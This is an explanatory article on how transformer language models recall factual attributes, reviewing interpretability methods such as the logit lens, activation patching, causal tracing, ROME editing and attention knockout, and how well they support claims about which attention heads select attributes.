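# Attribute extraction by attention heads, and how transformer circuits are validated

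## What a circuit is, and what it would mean for attention to extract an attribute

Attribute extraction is the step at which a language model, given a subject and a relation, retrieves the corresponding attribute. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "Beats Music is owned by", which a model that has learned the fact completes with "Apple". Such a model has presumably also learned to associate Beats Music with music, streaming and headphones. Some component of the network must therefore select the owner from among these associations, and the question is which component does so.

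The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the procedure a trained network carries out, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. In transformers, the networks behind most large language models, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately. The usual explanation of how transformers complete factual prompts is that MLP blocks look up many facts about the subject, information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and attention heads then retrieve the fact that matches the relation.

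A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at the last position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. GPT-2, an early model that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If an attribute is longer than one token, the prediction covers only its first token ("Wash" for "Washington").

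### The residual stream and the two parts of a head

A transformer keeps one vector for every token position and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2) that the model has learned for that token. Every head and every MLP block "reads" from the stream, which means only that it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it, which means that it adds a vector back. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector at position i after layer ℓ is

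x_i(ℓ) = x_i(ℓ−1) + a_i(ℓ) + m_i(ℓ)

where a_i is what the layer's attention heads add and m_i is what its MLP block adds. Followed through all the layers, this makes the last vector equal to the embedding plus the output of every head plus the output of every MLP block. Nothing overwrites anything. A component can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do exactly that.

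Standard descriptions of attention stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which obscures each head's separate contribution. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that this is equivalent to running the heads independently and adding their outputs. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single head contributes to the layer's output.

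Each head has two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") decides which positions the head attends to, by means of the attention weights

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Here x collects the vectors of all positions, and the entry A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j; the weights for any one i add up to 1. Working models also divide the scores by a constant and mask out later positions, so that a token can attend only to itself and to what comes before it. The OV part (for "output" and "value") decides what the head writes once it attends somewhere:

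h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

The symbol ⊗ means that A mixes positions while the matrix W_O W_V acts on each vector separately. For a single position i, the formula becomes h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j, a weighted sum of transformed vectors. The transformation passes through a low-dimensional space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so a head in a model of GPT-2's size moves only part of each vector.

In "Beats Music is owned by", the mask prevents the vector at "Music" from depending on the words after it. The vector is the same whether the prompt continues with "is owned by" or "was launched in", so what the model retrieves about Beats Music at that position cannot depend on which attribute is needed. The model has to select the attribute at a later position.

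The other consequence is that, once position i gives position j a certain weight, what the head writes from j depends only on the vector at j. The relation, which by then has reached the last position, can change how much a head attends to "Music", but not what the head writes from there. Elhage and colleagues found this limitation as a kind of bug in their one-layer models: a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". By the same reasoning, a single head cannot be a table with one entry for every pair of subject and relation. If attention selects the attribute, it must do so largely through which heads attend to the subject. One head might map companies to their owners and attend strongly when the prompt is about ownership, while another maps companies to their cities.

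### MLP blocks, the logit lens and direct logit attribution

An MLP block works on one position at a time. Geva and colleagues write its output as

m_i = W_F σ(W_I (a_i + x_i))

where W_I and W_F are learned matrices and σ is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately. The non-linearity allows a neuron in the block to respond to a combination of inputs (say "Beats" together with "Music") and to neither of them alone. It also makes the block hard to analyse. Elhage and colleagues left MLP blocks out of most of their framework and called the omission a major weakness, and Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still describe these layers as difficult to interpret, since a limited number of neurons has to represent a far larger number of concepts. For factual recall this is an awkward gap. The mathematics is cleanest for the component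 that is supposed to fetch the facts, and much less clean for the one that is supposed to supply them.

People can't interpret a vector of 1,600 numbers by reading it, so researchers translate it into words. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020), takes a vector from the middle of the network and multiplies it by the matrix that the model uses only at the end, to turn the final vector into logits. On GPT-2, early layers yield nonsense or words of roughly the right type, later layers yield better guesses, and the predicted distribution often comes close to the final one well before the last layer. nostalgebraist attributes this to the model's additive design, which tends to keep vectors in the same coordinates from layer to layer. But a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, in which case the logit lens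 would produce only gibberish.

The logit lens also does not reveal everything a vector contains. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 has to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the passage. The word becomes the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers, although the model must have kept some trace of it in earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. So it is informative if the lens shows "Apple" in the vector at "Music", but the attribute may still be there in another form if it does not.

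Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to one component at a time. Let w be the row of the final matrix that belongs to "Apple". The logit of "Apple" is the product of w with the last vector, and since that vector is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP block. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before the final matrix, makes this split slightly inexact unless the scale is held fixed, because the scale depends on the whole vector. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend working with the difference between two logits, for instance "Apple" minus "Google". If a component raises the logits of all company names by the same amount, its contribution cancels. They prefer logits to probabilities because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on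 the starting probability.

The word "direct" excludes any effect a head has through later components. If a head writes something that isn't recognisable as "Apple", and a later MLP block converts it into "Apple", the block gets all the credit.

### Graph and circuit

If every component reads a sum of earlier outputs, the model can be drawn as a network of nodes joined by edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines this computational graph with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and edges that carry the output of one node to the input of another. Because a component's output stays in the residual stream, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it, and even the small version of GPT-2 has 32,491 edges. Researchers can also choose smaller nodes. The five main models analysed in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have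 between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are single MLP neurons.

A circuit is a sparse subgraph of this graph that is supposed to carry out a given behaviour. The term comes from research on vision networks, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used it for a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Later definitions are based on how well the subgraph reproduces the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues require the minimal subgraph that behaves as the whole model does on the task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and acknowledge that what counts as the circuit then depends on the method. This looser definition is closer to practice, since researchers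 typically do not claim to have found the smallest such subgraph, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. Completeness (nothing missing) and minimality (nothing superfluous) need separate tests.

### Activation patching

Researchers find most circuits through activation patching, which involves running the model three times. The clean run uses the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", and the corrupted run names another company instead, such as one that Google owns. The experimenter stores the output of every component in both runs. The patched run repeats one of them but replaces a chosen component's output with its stored value from the other. The resulting change in the logit difference between "Apple" and "Google" measures what that component contributed.

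The difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that deal with the language. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the parts that determine which attribute the model recalls. This last pairing keeps the subject fixed and changes the relation, and it bears most directly on selection. Hanna and colleagues have a task with 190 prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", which they corrupt by substituting another capital. The relation is the same in both runs, so a component that handles only the relation has the same output in each. Patching that component changes nothing, so the experiment does not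 detect it.

Patching can also be done in two directions. "Noising" inserts corrupted values into a clean run to test whether a component was necessary, while "denoising" inserts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether the component was enough to bring the answer back. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only if it gets the right input from both A and B. Breaking either A or B then ruins the answer, but restoring only one of them achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted. If C needs the right input from only one of them, restoring A brings the answer back, but breaking A does no harm because B still provides the right input.

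Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Breaking the run identifies the head, the neuron and both words, while restoring it identifies only the neuron. But the neuron could not have produced the answer alone, because its stored value comes from a run in which everything before it was intact. A successful restoration therefore shows that all the needed information passes through a component, but not how many earlier components helped produce it. This is why null results need careful interpretation. *PatchLens* (2026), a presentation of the technique for non-experts, concludes from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere, which would be wrong about the head in the Nobel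 example.

Real models also contain backup heads, which do little until an experimenter disables another head and then take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, so disabling the original head revealed less than a third of its usual contribution.

Ablation means replacing a component's output to remove its contribution. Zero ablation inserts zeros, but zero is not inherently neutral, and a network that has never received such an input may fail for reasons that have little to do with the task. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of prompts, which preserves what the prompts have in common and removes what is particular to one of them. Resampling ablation inserts the component's output from another prompt, and if that is the corrupted prompt, the procedure is the same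 as breaking a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching between prompts, partly because it tends to keep the model nearer to its normal states. Hanna and colleagues regard mean ablation as a reasonable alternative.

### The faithfulness score

To test a whole circuit, experimenters ablate everything outside it at once. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and set the input of every node v to

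Σ_u [ k_uv z_u + (1 − k_uv) c_u ]

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes u, z_u is the output of u in the present run, c_u is its output in the corrupted run, and k_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is the model on the corrupted prompt. The normalised faithfulness score places the circuit between these two ends:

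faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Suppose the full model's logit difference between "Apple" and "Google" is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, and the circuit reaches 2.6. The score is (2.6 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.9. On the clean prompt, the full model makes "Apple" about 20 times as likely as "Google", and the circuit makes it about 13 times as likely.

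This score can overstate how well a circuit matches the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a logit difference can improve because a patch damages the model and flattens its preferences. In the example, a network with no preference between the two companies has a difference of 0 and still scores 0.25. Scores can also exceed 1. Some heads regularly reduce the model's preference for the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may reach a difference of 3.4 and score 1.1, even though it represents the model less accurately. A circuit's size also matters, since the whole model trivially scores 1. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges that recover at least 85 per cent of performance.

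### Mattering, sufficing and computing

People who report a circuit may be claiming that its parts matter for the behaviour, that they are sufficient for it, or that they compute what the accompanying explanation says. These claims are different, but people regularly treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

If ablating a circuit's parts lowers performance, that supports the claim that they matter, but it does not show that they matter for this task in particular, since ablating a component that every prediction needs would lower performance on any task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks and found that ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as ablating the task's own.

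The faithfulness score tests whether the circuit's parts are sufficient, but only relative to the corrupted prompt. If the corrupted prompt also ends in "is owned by", the components outside the circuit still carry the relation whether or not they are ablated, so the circuit can score 0.9 without containing anything that processes the relation. A high score also doesn't identify a unique subgraph. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models and found that circuits with different edges performed the same function.

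Neither test establishes what information the parts compute. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching along a path does not confirm which information the path carries. In the Nobel circuit, the head is supposed to pass on only "Nobel". One can check this by replacing its output with its output on a prompt that keeps "Nobel" but changes the second word. If the explanation is right, the model should still predict "Prize". Olah and colleagues went further with the vision network they studied, setting the weights of a curve detector by hand according to their account of how it worked. The result behaved much like the original.

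The claim that attention heads extract attributes is of this last kind. Only attention moves information between positions, so if "Apple" depends on "Beats Music", some head must matter. That leaves at least three possibilities. Heads might read the owner from the vector at "Music" and write "Apple" at the last position because the relation directed their attention there. They might instead carry over the identity of the company, and a later MLP block might combine it with the relation to produce "Apple"; Geva and colleagues say at the outset that attention heads, MLP blocks, or both could do the extracting. Or the heads might write several attributes of Beats Music regardless of the relation in the prompt, while other components raise the scores of company names in general, so that "Apple" scores highest only when these contributions are added together.

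All three possibilities could yield a small circuit with a high faithfulness score. Direct logit attribution helps identify the second, because the large contribution to "Apple" would come from an MLP block. To tell the first from the third, we have to keep Beats Music, change the relation, and check whether the same heads still write "Apple".

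## Blocking attention and reading its output: the three-step account of factual recall

The idea that attention heads extract the attribute builds on earlier work that gave MLP blocks the main role in factual recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject of a prompt instead of replacing it with another subject. One of the paper's prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 completes with "Seattle".

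### Restoring a damaged subject

In causal tracing, the corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of the embeddings themselves, so that the model usually loses the answer. The patched run keeps the noise but puts back one vector from the clean run, at one position and one layer. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

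IE = P(Seattle | noise, one clean vector) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

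A restored vector might help only because it identifies the Space Needle again, before the model has looked up the fact. To check this, the experimenters restored the clean vector but froze the MLP blocks at that position at their values from the noised run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers depended little on the MLP blocks. Freezing attention produced no such difference. The early vectors evidently have their effect through the middle MLP blocks, whose contribution is already present in the vectors from higher layers.

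Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP blocks recall memorised properties of the subject, and that attention in high layers copies the summed result to the last token. Copying does not explain how the model selects the city from the Space Needle's other properties. Causal tracing could not have located this selection, because it adds noise only to the subject and leaves the relation intact.

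Their second line of evidence came from editing. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the second matrix W of an MLP block as a store of pairs: a key k, which stands for the subject, goes in, and a value v, which stands for its properties, comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the subject's key k\*, searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and sets

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

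where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the gap between the wanted value and the present one. The new matrix maps k\* to v\* and disturbs other pairs as little as possible. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer in 99.8 per cent of cases after such edits. It is tempting to infer that the block had stored the old fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. They measured success as the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice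 of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

These figures need care because edits scored above 96 per cent on average at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variance explained by the layer presumably comes from edits failing at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 per cent. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that has little practical use and closely resembles tracing.

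They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". All blocks add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle MLP block could hold any given fact. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence of which block held the fact before. The method can also be applied outside MLP blocks, because any linear map can serve as a store of pairs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to three matrices in Mamba, which is not a transformer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* searches for the best edit at a given location, and describes a case in which the evidence from editing looks strong although the localisation clearly fails.

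None of this refutes causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues take to show where the model carries information about a fact, rather than where to intervene to change that fact.

### Blocking attention to the last position

Geva and colleagues started from this discrepancy and asked how the model retrieves a fact during a run. They studied GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on prompts from CounterFact, the dataset Meng's group had built to test edits. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, so the results describe successful recall and give little information about errors.

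Their main tool, attention knockout, cuts the connection between two positions. To stop position r from attending to position c, the experimenters extend the mask M, which the model adds to the attention scores to hide later tokens, and set

M_rc = −∞ for every head in the layer

The exponential of −∞ is zero, so c gets no weight. The remaining weights in the row still add up to 1, so a knockout also makes the heads attend more to the remaining positions. Each knockout spans nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Unlike causal tracing, which shows where information is located, a knockout shows where it has to travel.

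Blocking the last position from attending to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position in earlier layers than information about the subject. Subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject opened the prompt or came later. Of the subject's tokens, the last mattered most. Leaving only that token visible usually preserved the prediction, while hiding it typically lowered the answer's probability by 50 to 100 per cent.

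Some of this loss comes from blocking attention to the prompt's first token, which does substantial damage whatever word it is. Geva and colleagues attribute this to a positional bias in GPT-like models. When they left the first token visible, the largest loss from blocking the subject fell from 60 to 40 per cent, and in GPT-J the loss from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 fell from about 20 per cent to under 5. The two peaks still appeared in the same order.

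### What the subject's vector contains

By the time the last position draws on the subject, the subject's vector already carries many associations. The logit lens gives high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark" when applied to GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40. To measure this across many subjects, Geva and colleagues retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about each one and removed common words, which left about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2. The attributes rate is the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that appear among these candidates. At the subject's last token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. With the embeddings alone, even the best single token of a subject averaged only 19.3 per cent in GPT-2 and 28.6 per cent in GPT-J.

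To find out what adds the associations, the experimenters zeroed either the attention updates or the MLP updates to this vector for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP updates cut GPT-2's attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30 per cent. This is the evidence for subject enrichment. Causal tracing also implicates MLP blocks, but in later layers.

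However, this measure is rather loose. A token counts if it occurs in text about the subject, so "2020" may count as an attribute of Iron Man. A high rate also doesn't guarantee that the vector contains the attribute the prompt asks for. Geva and colleagues tested this more directly by feeding later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, before enrichment was complete. Attention then produced the right attribute up to 50 per cent less often. Using early vectors from the other positions caused a smaller drop. Most of the preparation at those positions seems to happen in the first layer, since attention produced the right attribute at a rate of 0.05 with raw embeddings and 0.59 with vectors taken one layer later.

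### Extraction events

For the third step, the experimenters applied the vocabulary projection to what attention adds at the last position. Let t\* be the token that the model finally predicts, and let t′ be the top token of the attention output at layer ℓ:

t′ = argmax(E a_N(ℓ))

where N is the last position and E the embedding matrix, which serves here as the map to vocabulary scores. If t′ = t\*, the layer has an extraction event. In GPT-2, attention had at least one such event in 68.2 per cent of the queries, with 2.15 extracting layers per query on average. MLP blocks had one in 31.3 per cent, with 0.38 layers on average. An attention event preceded the MLP event in 17.4 per cent of these latter examples, and in another 10.2 per cent attention had no event at all. In GPT-J the rates were 76.7 per cent for attention and 41 per cent for MLP blocks.

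Geva and colleagues then repeated the count while hiding some positions from the last one.

| Positions hidden from the last position | Attention events, GPT-2 (%) | Attention events, GPT-J (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| The whole subject | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| The subject's last token | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All non-subject tokens, including the last position itself | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| All non-subject tokens except the last position | 42.1 | 44.4 |
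| The last position itself | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| The subject's last token and the last position | 32.8 | 40.3 |
| Everything except the last position | 32.9 | 24.8 |
| Everything except the subject's last token | 23.5 | 31.3 |
| Everything except these two | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| Everything except the first token | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the subject or the relation more than halves the rate in GPT-2, so attention needs both to produce the attribute. The original interpretation also relies on the 44.4 per cent that remain when the last position can attend only to itself and the subject's last token, more than under any other restriction. The GPT-J results do not support this, because the same restriction leaves 34.8 per cent, less than hiding all the non-subject tokens leaves. In both models, over half of the original rate remains when the heads cannot attend to the subject's last token. They must then get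 the attribute, or something that helps them produce it, from elsewhere, perhaps from tokens that had already received it.

Geva and colleagues tested whether attention only passes on an attribute that already ranks first in the subject's vector. Across extraction events, the attribute's average rank in that vector was 999.5, compared with 1 in the attention output. A rank of 1,000 is still in the top 2 per cent of some 50,000 tokens, and a few very poor ranks can greatly raise the average. Even so, attention usually does much more than pass on the top-ranked token.

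The heads' weights offer a check that needs no prompt. Multiplying a head's OV matrix by the embeddings on both sides gives

G = Eᵀ W_VO E

a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary token, in which each row ranks the tokens that the head would promote if it attended to a given token. For 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, some head had the attribute among the top ten entries for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads extracted the attribute for at least a tenth of the queries each, and their tables contain hundreds of pairs such as "Korean" and "Seoul" or "Helsinki" and "Finnish".

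So some heads themselves store associations, which earlier work had credited to MLP blocks. But some of the matches are general regularities that hardly count as stored facts. One head maps "van" to "Amsterdam", which is right for the theologian Philippus van Limborch but would be wrong for many other people with "van" in their names. The table also applies the head to plain embeddings, while in a real run the head receives enriched vectors. For most extraction events, the search found no such head.

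An extraction event is only limited evidence of selection, because the attention output a_N(ℓ) is a sum over all heads in the layer. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the score of "Apple", while one of them also adds 3 to "Google", another adds 3 to "music" and the third adds 3 to "Sony". No head adds the most to "Apple", but the sum gives "Apple" 6 and every rival 3, so the layer counts as extracting. It would also count if a single head had retrieved the owner. The definition therefore cannot distinguish selection by one head from an additive account, in which many partial contributions together give the answer the highest score.

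It also doesn't account for the size of an update. An MLP block that adds 6 to "Google" and 5 to "Apple" doesn't count as an event, although it may contribute more to the final answer than an attention output that puts "Apple" first by a small margin. The gap between 68.2 and 31.3 per cent shows that attention outputs match the prediction more often than MLP outputs do, but not how much each contributes.

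Geva and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Projecting a vector to the vocabulary only approximates what it encodes, especially in early layers, though they doubt that this alone could explain the rise in the attributes rate. Also, when a knockout blocks attention between two positions in one layer, information may already have passed between them in an earlier one. Blocking several layers at once reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Backup heads may also make the measured loss too small.

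### Models that depart from the GPT pattern

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests of the subject's last token on 17 models, using 100 correctly completed prompts. Most of the GPT and LLaMA models relied on early MLP blocks, as GPT-2 XL does. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen, early attention had unusually large effects, both when the researchers restored its output in a noised run and when they set it to zero.

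A third test gave a conflicting result. Choe and colleagues restored the clean vector but held the most influential attention or MLP layer at its noised value. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reduced the restoration effect by 8 per cent for the attention layer and 84 per cent for the MLP layer. In the distilled DeepSeek model of the same size, the reductions were about zero and 84 per cent. Choe and colleagues believe that information bypasses a severed attention layer, and they trust the knockout more. A more cautious reading is that Qwen needs both kinds of component at this position, as the restoration results for the wider Qwen family also suggest.

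The split doesn't match model families exactly either. LLaMA-3.2-3B lost most when early attention was missing, GPT-2 Large showed a clear contribution from early attention, and one distilled model gave inconsistent results. Single-token subjects produced the same pattern, so Qwen's early attention is not simply assembling names from their tokens. None of MLP width, number of heads, attention type or vocabulary size explained the difference. These results concern only enrichment and leave open whether Qwen's later heads extract attributes at the last position, as GPT-2's seem to.

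Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, instead replaced one block's output at the last position with that block's output on another prompt. They measured the squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice that difference's variance across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block had the largest effect. Replacing its output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" lowered the right answer, "Yahoo", from rank 1 to rank 95.

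Comparing prompt pairs that shared the subject, the relation, or neither showed which part of the fact the first MLP block carried. The block's effect was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject did, so it carries mainly the relation. Attention in layer 9 showed the reverse pattern, with an effect of 0.067 when both differed and 0.014 when the subject was the same. Among heads in the last three layers, head 8 of layer 9 ranked highest.

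An early relation signal and a late subject signal fit the order that Geva and colleagues found, as does the sharp rise they saw after one layer. The early relation signal may be fairly superficial, though, because the first MLP block has access only to the last token and what one layer of attention has brought there. Part of the effect may therefore come from swapping "by" for "in".

How later blocks use this signal matters more for the question of selection. Guo, Du and Chen swapped early outputs and then held later blocks at their clean values. Holding late attention and late MLP blocks together undid 82 per cent of the disturbance. Late MLP blocks alone accounted for 57 points of this and late attention for 17. Attention's share would probably be larger if the relation worked mainly by steering attention towards the subject. The test covers whole blocks at one position and can't trace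 the path through single heads, but it suggests that late MLP blocks contribute considerably to turning the relation into an answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the strongest early signal was in the first attention block, so at this position too, Qwen uses attention where GPT-2 uses an MLP block.

The largest departure comes from models without a causal mask. Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and every position can attend to every other. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) adapted causal tracing to one of them, LLaDA-8B, by masking the subject instead of adding noise to it as Meng's group had done. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the answer, restoring the first attention layer gave 0.238, restoring the MLP blocks of the next eight layers gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943.

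The first attention layer brings the relation to the subject. It kept 84 per cent of its effect when the subject's tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, but 21 per cent when they could attend only to one another. The 84 per cent is approximate, because the standard errors are around a fifth of that estimate. The MLP blocks then look up the fact from a vector that already combines subject and relation. Dream-7B, a second diffusion model, behaved the same way, as did LLaDA when the object was visible and the subject hidden.

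In such a model, the look-up can be specific to the relation from the start, and no later head has to pick the owner from a long list of associations. The separate steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J are thus partly due to the causal mask, which stops the vector at "Music" from using "is owned by". But the mask doesn't enforce this separation in every prompt. In "The headquarter of WWE is in", a prompt Geva and colleagues used, most of the relation comes before the subject. They found that subject information moves to the last position in the same layers for such prompts as in other prompts, but this doesn't show whether the vector at "WWE" already favours the city.

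## Attribution head by head: does one head select the attribute, or do many add up to it?

Geva and colleagues suggested that the relation, once it reaches the last position, acts as a query that picks the matching attribute out of the subject's vector, though they measured extraction only for whole attention layers. On this selection account, a head that extracts people's sports should attend to the person much more when the prompt is about sport than when it is about nationality. On the additive account, the head promotes the sport in both cases, and the right answer ranks first only because other components promote tokens of the requested kind.

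Suppose the prompt is "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", and that one head reads from the subject and another from the relation. These hypothetical numbers are what each head adds to the logits:

| Token | Head reading the subject | Head reading the relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Lakers | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| tennis | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| USA | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| golf | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

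Neither head adds the most to "basketball", but "basketball" has the highest total. It leads "Lakers" by 1.3, which makes it about 3.7 times as likely. If the prompt ends in "is from the country of" instead, a different relation head might add 1.6 to "France", 1.5 to "USA" and 1.4 to "Spain". "USA" then has the highest total, 3.0, although the subject head still adds 1.8 to "basketball". On the selection account, that 1.8 should mostly disappear, because the head would no longer attend to Bryant.

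### Splitting a head's output by source

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue for the additive account, mainly from experiments on the open model Pythia-2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations with 6 to 15 subjects each. The dataset is small because the model had to have learned each fact and output it when prompted, and the first token had to identify the answer unambiguously. This restricted the prompts mostly to categories such as sports, countries and cities. For each prompt they also compiled other attributes of the subject and other possible answers to the relation, to see what else a head promotes.

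Because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, they could split its direct logit attribution for "basketball" by source:

score = Σ_j A_Nj (w · W_O W_V x_j)

Here N is the last position and w is the row of the final matrix for "basketball". Separately adding up the terms for the subject's tokens and the terms for the relation's tokens shows how much of the head's contribution comes from each.

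Chughtai and colleagues measure how much the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens each contribute to the right answer through a given head, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. They call it a subject head for that relation if the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Among the ten strongest heads for each prompt, 37 per cent were subject heads, 33 per cent relation heads and 30 per cent mixed heads. GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B also had all three types for the two relations tested.

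These categories depend only on which tokens a head attends to, so they can't distinguish the accounts. A head that attends to Bryant only when the prompt is about sport would also count as a subject head. We can distinguish the accounts by changing the relation and checking whether the head's contribution persists.

### Heads that misfire

Subject heads often keep promoting an attribute when the prompt asks for a different one. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some still substantially promote "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. They compared attention patterns across prompts that asked for Jordan's sport, country, language and other attributes. Head 17 of layer 22 (L22H17) attended strongly to Jordan in every prompt. It promotes basketball and no other sport, and it attends less to athletes from other sports, so its attention depends more on the subject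 than on the relation.

Other heads varied with the prompt, mostly without an interpretable pattern. Only a handful of the cases found fit the selection account, all involving country attributes. For example, L17H2, which extracts countries, cities and currencies, attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city. The published comparison of attention patterns covers several heads but only one very famous subject, so it doesn't establish how common misfiring is.

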